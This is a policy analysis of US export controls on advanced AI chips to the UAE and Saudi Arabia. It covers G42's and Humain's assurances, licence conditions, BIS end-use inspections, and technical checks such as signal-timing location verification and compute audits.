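The United States began to require licences for advanced chips going to the UAE and Saudi Arabia in November 2023, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules*. Under the rule, officials were to presume approval unless the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. But Axios reported that worries about China delayed the approvals that G42's partnership with Microsoft depended on.

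G42 made its first public promise in December 2023, when its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. The statement was not legally binding, and any company that wanted Nvidia chips had reason to make the same promise at the time.

G42 did act on its promise. It said it would remove Huawei's equipment from its systems, and it sold its stakes in Chinese companies. But Bloomberg found that a fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon had taken over those investments, as Axios noted. This shows that a promise by one company may do little to restrict a person who oversees several. It is not evidence of diversion, because owning shares in a Chinese company does not supply it with chips.

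The most detailed commitment dates from April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies signed what Microsoft called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. The American and Emirati governments advised on it, but despite its name, Microsoft (2025) describes it as a binding framework between two private companies. Talal Al Kaissi, who runs G42's cloud unit, Core42, has nevertheless said that the UAE signed the agreement, according to The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026).

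The agreement requires both companies to meet or exceed American standards on physical security, cybersecurity, export controls, technology transfer and know-your-customer checks, among other things. Unlike Malaysia's permit rule, it therefore covers rented computing power as well as onward shipment. Microsoft has described the agreement's subjects but not its clauses, so outsiders cannot tell how large a customer must be before G42 traces its ultimate owner, or whether Microsoft must tell the US government if G42 fails an audit.

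Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in 2024 that the company could seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London, so enforcement would not depend on Emirati courts. But Microsoft would be pursuing a company that it partly owns and whose board includes Smith. Microsoft's need for American licences for its own Emirati data centres probably matters more, because it could lose them over a scandal at G42.

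The Emirati government made its own commitment in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi and the two governments announced an AI partnership. The partnership includes a data-centre campus that is eventually meant to draw five gigawatts, more than three times Malaysia's current total. According to a White House fact sheet, the UAE agreed to align its national security regulations further with American ones, including protections against diversion. The UAE also promised to match its investments at home with investments in American data centres.

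The public descriptions of the partnership are much less specific about security than about money, and they do not set out a right of inspection or a penalty. Hdeel Abdelhady, an export-control lawyer quoted in EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), said outsiders do not know how the agreements between the two countries are linked.

On 14 January 2026 the UAE signed the Pax Silica declaration, part of a State Department initiative on supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. Such declarations usually create political commitments rather than legal duties. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* presents the signature as a mark of trust and lists Singapore among the other participants. Ten months later, according to A&O Shearman, BIS named Singapore as one of five countries with an unacceptable risk of chip diversion. American officials evidently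 did not consider participation in Pax Silica enough to rule out that risk.

G42 made the most ambitious promise in February 2026, when it announced its "intent to develop and implement" a stronger system for protecting American chips. The system includes what G42 calls a Common Operating Picture, a shared view of how its chips are being used. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that it would use cryptographic tracking and verify end users. Combs (2026) reported in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* that Helberg called it a voluntary pilot that "could" let American officials see whether anyone was misusing G42's clusters.

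The UAE Embassy goes further, saying that the system tracks every workload and every token (the small unit of text that a language model processes), checks continuously that only authorised users have access, and gives American partners a live view. If the system works as described, American officials would have a record of remote users, which nobody has in Malaysia. Whether anyone can verify such monitoring is a separate technical problem.

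Even a perfect system would cover only part of the country, because Helberg was describing clusters that G42 uses and owns. An Emirati ministry, or another company in Sheikh Tahnoon's group, could run chips outside the system. G42 could also narrow or end a voluntary pilot without breaking any legal duty, unless it has made a binding promise that is not public.

| Commitment | Who made it | Binding in law? | What is public |
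|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping Chinese suppliers, 2023 | G42 | No | An interview and later statements |
| Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, 2024 | G42 and Microsoft | Yes, between the companies | Its subjects, but few details |
| AI partnership, May 2025 | The Emirati and American governments | Unclear | Summaries by both governments |
| Pax Silica, January 2026 | The Emirati government | Probably not | General aims and participants |
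| Common Operating Picture, February 2026 | G42 | Apparently not | A general description |

The commitments that would be most useful to an inspector all come from the company G42. The UAE government's own promises are much vaguer, although only the government could make every company in the country follow the same rules.

### The conditions on the chips

The strictest known terms are in American export licences. A licence binds the exporter, so these terms don't depend on anyone trusting the UAE.

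According to Axios's sources, the licence that Microsoft received for an Emirati facility in 2024 required it to keep out personnel from Country Group D:5, which includes China, and anyone on the Entity List. The restrictions covered people physically in China, the Chinese government and employees of organisations headquartered there. The licence also barred the use of the chips to train models for people from those countries. Microsoft and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so this account comes only from two or three anonymous people. Microsoft has since confirmed that the licences had strict cybersecurity and national security conditions, without specifying them.

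A ban on personnel from Chinese organisations would stop a Chinese laboratory from renting the chips openly, but it would work less well against an intermediary that hid its Chinese client.

The number of advanced chips the US allows to be exported to the two countries has grown quickly. Under the Biden administration, Microsoft received licences to accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips, an older model than the H100, in the UAE. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s. Two months later, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s.

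The table converts these figures into H100s using total processing performance (TPP), taking a TPP of 4,992 for an A100 and about 54,000 for each chip in a GB300 system. The conversions are rough. Microsoft did not explain how it calculated its A100 equivalents, and TPP can overstate the performance of newer chips because it counts their fastest low-precision calculations.

| Approval | Announced quantity | Approximate TPP | Approximate H100 equivalent |
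|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE, before 2025 | 21,500 A100 equivalents | 107 million | 6,800 |
| Microsoft in the UAE, September 2025 | 60,400 A100 equivalents | 302 million | 19,000 |
| G42, November 2025 | 35,000 GB300 equivalents | 1.89 billion | 119,000 |
| Humain, November 2025 | 35,000 GB300 equivalents | 1.89 billion | 119,000 |

The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have given a whole country a maximum quota of 1.58 billion TPP in return for its government's assurances. G42's approval alone was about a fifth larger. Misuse of even a small share of that computing power would be serious. Chinese companies would need to rent only 223 of G42's 35,000 chips, or about 0.6%, to exceed the limit on remote access that BIS set in November 2026.

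The Commerce Department made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them, so only BIS and the companies know what the reports must contain. The department said BIS was still discussing the requirements with the companies and would monitor compliance.

### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Saudi Arabia launched Humain in May 2025 under its Public Investment Fund, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs. The kingdom signed its own AI partnership with the United States that November, just before the Commerce Department approved the chip exports. The White House said the partnership would protect American technology from foreign influence, but that description is too broad to identify any specific safeguard.

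By March 2026, the Trump administration was reportedly demanding assurances from Saudi Arabia. If Saudi Arabia has given them, their terms are not public, so outsiders cannot judge whether they cover rented computing power. Less is also known about Humain's duties than about G42's, because Humain has no well-known counterpart to the Microsoft–G42 agreement.

Saudi institutions have also had commercial ties with Chinese technology firms. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023, and in 2024 a venture fund owned by the state oil company, Saudi Aramco, invested in the Chinese laboratory Zhipu AI. The United States put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025. None of this broke a known promise about chips, but to honor its assurances, the Saudi government would have to keep American technology away from companies that other parts of the state do business with.

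Critics can at least test the UAE's larger set of commitments. Humain's reliability depends mostly on unpublished licence conditions and on how closely BIS checks compliance with them. The July 2026 US upgrade covered only the UAE, and Morrison Foerster reports that BIS's November rule restored the earlier licence requirements for the country groups that included Saudi Arabia in 2023. Humain therefore presumably still needs licences, so BIS can reconsider before each large shipment.

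### Huawei, missiles and a port

The most serious allegation against G42 predates all these commitments. According to press reports based on anonymous sources, the United States obtained intelligence in 2022 that technology from G42 had reached Huawei and then helped China's missile programme. G42 denies the allegation.

The intelligence is not public, so readers cannot tell whether the assessment rests on one intercepted conversation or several independent sources. The people who described it to reporters may have opposed the Gulf chip deals, which would give them a motive to leak the most damaging material. Even if the account is accurate, public reports do not show that the technology came from the United States or that G42 broke a law or a promise by supplying it.

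There are also reasons not to dismiss the allegation. In the Rabta and ring-magnet cases, American intelligence was right about the supplies, while the governments concerned denied or played down their role. G42's denial is weak evidence against the allegation, since the company would deny it whether or not it was true.

The later approvals are similarly ambiguous. Officials in two administrations licensed chips for G42 or its partner after 2022. They may have thought the intelligence was weak, that G42 had since changed, or that other American interests mattered more. But the House select committee on China found in 2024 that G42 had "extensive ties" to Chinese firms involved in surveillance and military research.

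If the allegation is true, it matters most as evidence about G42's leadership. Sheikh Tahnoon chaired G42 in 2022 and still does. A company can replace Huawei's equipment in a year or two, but its owners' willingness to help a Chinese partner may last longer. None of this is evidence that the chips approved since 2024 have been diverted.

Reports about China's military presence in the UAE include an Emirati response that could be checked. In November 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that American intelligence agencies suspected China of secretly building a military facility at a port near Abu Dhabi. Anwar Gargash, an adviser to the UAE's president, said the next month that the country had stopped the work because of American concerns, though it did not accept that the site was military. In 2023 the Washington Post reported that leaked American intelligence documents indicated construction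 had resumed about a year after the halt.

If the documents were right, the UAE stopped the work when its ally complained, but the work later resumed. The documents might have been wrong, since analysts were interpreting activity at a commercial port where a Chinese company operates lawfully. An American official who hears that the UAE has dealt with a concern about chips should still check again a year later.

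### The case for trusting the UAE

Supporters first cite the UAE's record with other American technology. A fund owned by Abu Dhabi has long controlled GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker that produces classified chips for the American military. The UAE has a civil nuclear programme under a 2009 agreement with the United States, and American customs officers at Abu Dhabi's airport check travellers before they fly to the United States. The UAE embassy presents all three as evidence that the country protects American technology.

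The nuclear agreement is the best of these precedents. The UAE made a legally binding promise not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, the two routes to material for a bomb, and there is no public evidence that it has done either. It gave up something of strategic value and accepted international inspection. But an enrichment plant is much easier to detect than a change of customer on a rented server.

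GlobalFoundries is weaker evidence, because it makes its classified chips in New York and Vermont, where American officials can enforce American law. The American customs post shows that the UAE doesn't regard American officers on its soil as an affront to its sovereignty, and BIS also keeps an export control officer in the country. Singapore and Malaysia, in contrast, have stressed that they don't enforce American controls. But examining a state-backed company's customer records is very different from screening passengers, and the Emirati government might resist it.

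Helberg made a more direct argument in February 2026, testifying that the UAE works to address concerns the United States raises about transactions involving China. He added that most American partners, including Canada, prompt similar concerns. He is better informed than outside critics because he sees some of these exchanges as an official, but he was also defending his administration's policy and mentioned the UAE's $1.4 trillion investment pledge in the same testimony.

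Supporters can also argue that the UAE would lose too much by cheating. Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba describes the country as "all-in on American tech", and a five-gigawatt campus built around American chips would lose much of its value if new ones stopped arriving. The leadership therefore has a strong reason to avoid large, obvious diversion to China. It has less reason to prevent a few hundred chips from being rented through an intermediary, because American officials might never notice.

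The threat to stop supplies also has to be believable. EnterpriseAM points out that the UAE has invested in leading American AI companies and that Microsoft, a G42 shareholder with influence in Washington, wants the chip supply to continue. These financial ties may make the UAE more careful, but they also give the United States more to lose by punishing a breach.

The large approvals have only a short public track record. Al Otaiba announced in May 2026 that the first chips had arrived, so G42 has had them for only about seven months. The lack of scandals in that time is mildly encouraging, but officials took years to discover several of the earlier weapons sales.

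### Did the United States reverse itself in 2026?

In July 2026 the United States moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a list of its most trusted export partners. In November Holland & Knight described a new licence requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE, with an exception for approved recipients. The July text suggests that little changed for the UAE in November, although the new requirement looks like a reversal.

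BIS's July rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), moved the UAE from Country Group D:4, a list of countries of concern for missile technology, to A:5. BIS was enforcing its licence requirement for the most powerful chips against D:4 countries, so the move would normally have ended the requirement for the UAE. But BIS stated in the preamble that it would keep enforcing the requirement for the UAE unless the recipient and all end users were on an approved list.

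The list consists of Emirati government agencies, G42, Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, and their subsidiaries. Ordinary trading companies in Dubai still needed licences after the upgrade.

In July the requirement for the most powerful chips rested on the worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, even though BIS had mostly stopped enforcing the rest of that rule. BIS amended the regulations that month to name the UAE for a less powerful category of chips, which the worldwide requirement did not cover.

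In November BIS formally repealed the worldwide requirement. Because the UAE has A:5 status, any company there could then have bought the most powerful chips without a licence if BIS had not named the UAE for those chips as well. The "new" requirement therefore appears to preserve the July arrangement. BIS's announcement of the rule in *News and Updates* does not mention the UAE, and the UAE is not among the five countries that BIS named as diversion risks.

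| Date | Does a top AI chip need a licence for the UAE? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Before 10 July 2026 | Yes | The UAE was in Country Group D:4 |
| From 10 July 2026 | Yes, except for approved recipients | BIS kept enforcing a worldwide rule against the UAE |
| From 19 November 2026 | Yes, except for approved recipients | BIS named the UAE in place of the worldwide rule |

The July upgrade is also weaker evidence of trust than it sounds. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) explains that the rule widened access to licence exceptions but left the underlying licence requirements in place. The official table lists the UAE as a member of A:5 but of none of the four international export-control groups it also covers. For AI chips, BIS decided to trust named organisations rather than every company under Emirati jurisdiction.

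BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justifies the change by citing the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion, but also its military partnership with the United States, its support for the American operation against Iran and its investment commitments. The UAE adopted its export-control law in 2007 but spent most of the next two decades outside Country Group A:5, so the war and the investments may explain the timing better than any improvement in its controls.

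Chips exported under a licence are subject to its conditions, but the July list sets no limit on how many chips G42 may receive and imposes no inspection or reporting duties. BIS may have agreed such duties with G42 privately. Without them, the company's safeguards for new chips would depend more on its own promises. Al Kaissi said in July that Core42 would keep the security measures it had designed with American and Microsoft advice, and denied suggestions that it would relax them.

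The list also includes the Emirati defence ministry and armed forces. If they buy chips, the government will be vouching for its own military, without even an intermediary like Microsoft that has something to lose in the United States.

BIS noted in July that being on the list does not override its controls on prohibited users and uses. Those controls include the November rule on remote access, so the rule also applies to G42's suppliers.

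But in November BIS also abolished a scheme that had offered firmer checks. From 2024, a data centre could apply to become a "validated end user" and receive chips under a general authorisation. It had to disclose its customers and accept visits by American officials, and its government might have had to give assurances, according to Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*. The published rules for the UAE's approved list contain no equivalent requirements.

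The approvals of G42 and Core42 expire automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. According to the rule's preamble, the two companies must apply again if they have not become "U.S. companies" by then. Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a condition and did not know how G42 could meet it. G42 might only need to register in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority stake to an American buyer. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about such a sale. G42 told EnterpriseAM only that it already had substantial American ties and would comply with all applicable requirements.

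If G42 applies again instead, the Commerce Secretary will have 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The criteria include the company's compliance capabilities and its record. That gives G42 a reason to behave well until April and lets BIS compare the company's reports with the chips in its racks. But 30 days is little time to trace the customers of a company with tens of thousands of chips, so BIS would need to start before the application arrives.

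American ownership would make the assurance less dependent on the Emirati state, because American courts could order the company to produce records wherever it kept them. But the servers would still be in Abu Dhabi, where American officials could not enter the building without the Emirati government's consent. American ownership would also damage one of G42's main selling points, its offer to governments of "sovereign AI", meaning computing power that stays under the customer's legal and political control. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" that offer.

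## Can inspections and technical checks make an assurance trustworthy?

American officials could use G42's planned Common Operating Picture to test a government's assurance. They can also visit a data centre, time a chip's response to a signal, or examine a cloud operator's customer records. These checks are good at establishing where chips are, but they reveal much less about who benefits from the computing.

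### What a visit can establish

BIS specialists choose end-use checks by searching shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky transactions. They notify the foreign government, the company or both, and an export control officer arranges a date with the American embassy and the host government, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026). After the visit the officer recommends one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the buyer is using the goods as declared, "unfavourable" means there are signs of a breach, and "unverified" means the officer could not complete the check.

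The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the year to September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before the goods were shipped. The total covers everything BIS controls, including firearms and machine tools, so the number involving AI chips is unknown. Officers stationed abroad carried out about 88% of the checks. There were 12 such officers in June 2025, according to Axios (2025), which works out at about 135 checks each, or more than one every two working days. Dozens of countries had no officer of their own, according to an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026).

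The number of officials abroad has since grown. In testimony to Congress, *FY27 BIS Budget*, the head of BIS put it at 25 in July 2026 and asked for money to raise it to 65 (Kessler, 2026). He said BIS's enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that its officials had more cases and leads than they could handle.

Results are available for 676 checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that concerned Russia or Belarus. BIS rated 544 favourable, 38 (about 6%) unfavourable and 94 (about 14%) unverified. BIS cited the combined share of unfavourable and unverified results, almost 20%, as evidence that the checks work. This share shows that officers find problems, but it is not an estimate of how often buyers in general break the rules, because BIS picked these shipments for looking risky. The State Department, which runs separate checks on arms exports, had unfavourable results in less than a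 third of the cases it closed in fiscal year 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

We can learn little about a host government from the unverified cases alone, because an officer gives the same rating whether the government blocks a visit, a company refuses to cooperate or nobody can find the company's office. BIS should at least treat these firms with more suspicion afterwards, but it often didn't. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that 15 of the 94 were missing from the watch list that BIS uses to screen later licence applications, and that BIS had taken more than a year to add another 23.

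A favourable rating can also be wrong. American prosecutors allege that the men charged in the Super Micro smuggling case prepared dummy servers for an inspection after the real ones had gone to China. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the dummies carried copied labels and serial numbers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm. The paper advises inspectors to check that the equipment works and to look for signs that the labels have been tampered with. If they have time, they can also verify a chip's identity through the secret key that its manufacturer built into it.

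Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of opening every rack. If a tenth of the chips that a data centre should hold are missing and inspectors choose 30 serial numbers at random, the chance that at least one belongs to a missing chip is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If only 1% are missing, the chance falls to 26%, and inspectors would need to check about 300 numbers to reach 95%. Sampling works only if inspectors have a reliable list of what should be there and the operator cannot steer them towards particular racks.

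Avellar and Grunewald also propose a check that doesn't require a site visit. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner a day or two to send those chips to an American embassy or consulate. A chip in China would be hard to retrieve in time. The owner could claim that a chip had failed, but a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that operators replaced only about 0.45% a year. At that rate, an owner of 10,000 chips could plausibly blame faults for about 45 missing chips a year, but not for 1,000.

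All these methods need some help from the host state. It must admit the officers, and requiring less notice gives an operator less time to stage a display. It can also send its own police, who can demand records that visiting American officials cannot. Singapore sent police when BIS officials visited Megaspeed in June 2025.

### Did the threat of blacklisting open doors in China?

China long refused this kind of help. Former BIS officials said China's commerce ministry had obstructed checks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better’ End-Use Checks in China* (2022). By late 2022, China had not allowed BIS to make a check for more than two years.

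On 7 October 2022, BIS set deadlines for host governments to allow checks on companies. If a government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would put the company on its Unverified List, which makes exporting to it harder. After 60 more days, BIS would start moving the company to the Entity List. The accompanying rule made a host government's "sustained lack of cooperation" a ground for listing a company (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). Because the restrictions fell on the company, it had a reason to lobby its government to allow the check. BIS added 31 organisations to the Unverified List that day, including the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC (Export Compliance Daily, 2022).

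The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) has the best figures on what happened next. The figures cover checks after shipment. Fiscal year 2023 began six days before the new policy.

| Fiscal year | Checks approved for China and Hong Kong |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 |
| 2021 | 84 |
| 2022 | 62 |
| 2023 | 238 |
| 2024 | 174 |

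The average rose from 77 a year before the policy to 206 a year after it. The figures cover checks that BIS approved, and its officers never carried out 23 of the 642. They also include Hong Kong, which may explain why they are well above zero for the years when China was blocking visits.

BIS's own counts for China are consistent with this. It completed more than 90 end-use checks there in about seven months (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China*, 2023) and over 130 in the policy's first year (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change*, 2024).

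The end of China's coronavirus lockdowns could also explain the improved cooperation. Matthew Axelrod, then the top enforcement official at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), credited the policy in 2023, but The Star's *Senior US official praises China’s cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024) dates the improvement he praised from the end of the lockdowns. The timing favours the policy, because China began lifting its restrictions in early December 2022 and BIS took 26 organisations off the Unverified List on 16 December, after successful checks. Officials must have arranged at least some of those visits while the restrictions were still in place. BIS also says that the October announcement led directly to the scheduling of checks in China.

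Russia faced the same policy but did not cooperate, and BIS moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List. Russian companies had already lost access to most of the American technology they might have wanted, so they had little left to lose, while Chinese companies could still buy a great deal. The comparison suggests that the threat of consequences leads a host state to cooperate when its firms still have something to lose, as data-centre operators in Malaysia and the Gulf do.

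The policy secured access for inspectors, but access does not guarantee that companies are honest. These figures don't show how many of the checks in China uncovered diversion, or whether companies had prepared for them. The number of checks also fell by about a quarter in 2024, though this may only be because BIS had cleared a backlog the year before.

The threat depends on BIS being willing to carry it out. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since 9 October 2025. She also cited reports that it had held back from listing more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks. A host government might have concluded that obstructing an inspection carried little risk. BIS's move against Megaspeed in November 2026 made the threat more believable again, though that case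 concerned suspected diversion, not a blocked inspection.

### How a delayed signal reveals where a chip is

A location check uses a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and returns it. The signature shows which chip replied, and the time taken limits how far the chip can be from the server.

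Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in empty space. The signal has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

A chip that replies in 10 milliseconds is therefore within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. It is usually much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the equipment along the way adds delay.

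Whether 1,000 kilometres is good enough depends on where the server is. The table gives the reply time that would rule out a particular place, using approximate straight-line distances.

| Landmark server in | Place to rule out | Distance | A chip there cannot reply in less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan, in southern China | 1,950 km | 19 milliseconds |
| Bangkok | The southern tip of Yunnan, in China | 800 km | 8 milliseconds |
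| Dubai | The southern coast of Iran | 150 km | 1.5 milliseconds |

A chip that replies to a server in Singapore in 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of it, which rules out Hainan and mainland China. The chip could still be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia, because Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta are both within that distance. If the server were in Bangkok, the chip could be in a small part of Yunnan, and if it were in Dubai, the chip could be in much of Iran. Using more servers narrows the possible locations, since the chip must be within the distance limit for each one.

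A slow reply doesn't show where a chip is. If a chip registered in Johor takes 40 milliseconds to reply to a signal from Singapore, it might be in Shanghai, or it might be in Johor on a badly routed connection. The owner can always add delay. Officials should treat repeated slow replies as a reason to visit, and they can make fast replies a condition of further sales.

Making a distant chip look close is harder. Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could use private high-speed links to shorten the delay. That would fool a system that estimates distance from ordinary internet traffic, but no link can carry signals faster than light. The limit of 200 kilometres per millisecond assumes ordinary glass fibre. Radio links and hollow fibres carry signals at close to 300 kilometres per millisecond, which would raise the distance limit for a 10-millisecond reply to about 1,500 kilometres. A careful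 official would use the higher speed when deciding which locations a reply rules out.

Smugglers could also attack the landmark server, or extract a chip's secret key and have a computer near the server answer for the chip. The check's reliability therefore depends partly on who controls the keys and the servers. An American company or agency could run a server in Singapore to check chips in Johor without relying on anyone in Malaysia.

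A chip can respond only when it is switched on and connected, so the method does not cover chips in shipment or storage, when smugglers may divert them. The host must also let the signals out of the country, and some secure data centres have no outside connection.

Even a perfect location check would not show whether a chip is being rented out or to whom. A check on a chip in Johor gives the same result whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing.

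### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Developers have shown that a basic version works on Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is building its own. As of August 2026, Avellar and Grunewald described Nvidia's version as optional software that would time signals to servers run by Nvidia. It was due to appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. They estimated that developing the chip's internal software would cost under $1 million, and that a worldwide network of landmark servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Both sums are small compared with the price of one large cluster.

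Because the software is optional, a smuggler would leave it off. A host state could fix this by requiring the software on all advanced chips run in its territory. A promise to do so would be more valuable than a general promise to prevent diversion, because Nvidia could tell American officials which registered chips had never responded.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require AI chips to have a working location-verification mechanism before export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Super Micro indictment a week earlier had given the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

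In mid-July the bill was due to be included in an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill, though negotiations were not settled, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks's office. Congress usually completes the defence bill around the end of the year. Legis1 explains that the Commerce Department would have 180 days from enactment to impose the requirement. A law passed in December 2026 might therefore not affect shipments until June 2027.

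The Act might not require signal timing even then. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier version, would also have allowed regular on-site audits, or a certificate from an American-based company that it still controlled all its chips. If the final rules keep the certificate option, some exporters could comply by giving their own assurance.

Nvidia has objected to "backdoors" and "kill switches" in its chips. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause stating that the bill does not require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning. This should make the bill easier for host governments to accept, because a system that only reports a chip's location would not let the United States switch off a country's data centres.

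### Checking who rents the chips

Checks on rented computing depend on records that belong to the cloud operator. Ansari (2026) surveys 20 technical methods in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and rates how ready each one is. "Deployable" means that at least a working prototype exists, "near-term" means that the method still needs engineering but no basic research, and "requires R&D" means that there is no working prototype. Avellar and Grunewald rate maturity and effectiveness separately. Both sets of ratings are the researchers' judgements, not field test results.

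| Check | What it can confirm | What it misses | What the operator or host must allow | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know-your-customer checks | Who the customer claims to be, and its recorded owners | A client hidden behind the customer | Disclosure of ownership and contracts | Established for chip buyers (Avellar and Grunewald); near-term for cloud customers (Ansari) |
| Independent audits of those checks | Whether the supplier asked the right questions | Customers the supplier left out | Access to the supplier's files | Relatively established (Avellar and Grunewald) |
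| Audits of computing supplied | How much each customer used | Use through other operators or names | Usage logs and bills | Novel as an audit (Avellar and Grunewald); the billing data are deployable (Ansari) |
| Workload classification | Whether a job looks like AI training | Whose model it is | Data on power, network and chip activity | Deployable with cooperative operators (Ansari) |
| Power monitoring | Whether large machines are running | What they are computing | Electricity readings | Deployable for rough detection (Ansari) |
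| Metering on the chip | How many calculations the chip has made | Who benefits from them | Chips with new security hardware | Requires R&D (Ansari) |

Auditors calculate how much computing an operator supplied by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the time they ran and the share of peak speed they achieved. Suppose an operator rents 758 H100s to one customer for 90 days. Each chip can make roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second at peak, and large training runs might achieve 40% of that. The total is about 2.4 × 10²⁴ calculations.

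An operator could halve that figure by claiming that the chips achieved only 20%. Hiding the chips' running time would be harder, since the customer should have paid for 758 × 24 × 90, or about 1.64 million chip-hours. At up to 700 watts each, the chips alone would also have used up to 1.1 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. An auditor who compares logs, bills and electricity records can therefore catch a false report unless the operator has falsified all of them consistently.

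The November 2026 rule makes this kind of audit more useful than it was when Avellar and Grunewald wrote, because cloud access was then largely unregulated. But BIS's limit of 12 million TPP applies to the capacity a data centre provides, not the total work a customer does over time, so auditors would need records of how many chips each customer had at once. They would also need to combine records from several operators to find a customer that had split its work between them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest doing this with a system like the one banks use to share fraud warnings.

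Automatic classification could help auditors decide which jobs to examine. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Even at that accuracy, most flags could be wrong if training runs are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are training runs and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job. It would correctly flag 95 training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs, so only about one flag in six would be right. Researchers have also not systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work. Identifying training also reveals very little in a data centre built for AI, where most large jobs are training anyway.

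An attested workload would go further, because the chip would sign a record of the software it had loaded and an outsider would not have to trust the operator's logs. Chips can already use their keys to prove their identity, but Ansari puts cryptographic proof of what training took place among the least mature methods. Metering on the chip is similarly far off. The H100 already counts its own calculations, but its counters were designed for debugging and are not secure against tampering by the owner. The survey cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common. If work began in April 2026, they would therefore become common between late 2031 and 2034.

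Even then, a signed record could prove that a particular program ran on particular chips for 90 days, but not that the customer kept the finished model. An intermediary like the Singaporean engineering firm in the earlier example could pass every check and then send the model to its Chinese client.

### Who checks a system that the host's own firm has built?

G42's monitoring system raises a further problem, because the company that American officials want to check would supply much of the evidence. A live display shows only what the software sends it, so if G42 can change the software, edit the logs or leave a cluster out, officials are still relying on the company's word.

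Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq that relying on a state's declarations is risky. Before 1991, the IAEA concentrated on inspecting declared facilities there and missed a secret weapons programme. It later began to assess a country's nuclear activities as a whole, using a wider range of information. The equivalent for chips would be to start from Nvidia's and BIS's records of chips sent to the UAE and look for any that the system does not show.

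American officials could also control the parts that are easiest to abuse. They could keep their own copy of the logs as the system produces them, so that nobody could alter past records unnoticed. They could have an outside laboratory confirm that the software in the data centre matches the version it examined. They could also test G42's customer checks by trying to rent chips through an invented company with a concealed Chinese owner. The Emirati government would have to agree to such tests in principle, without knowing when they would happen.

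Private auditors might do much of this work, since BIS has so few people abroad. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS accredit them, but no accreditation system exists yet. An auditor that G42 chose and paid would have a reason to overlook problems to keep a large client. It would be safer for BIS to choose the auditor, collect the fee from the company and receive the report directly.

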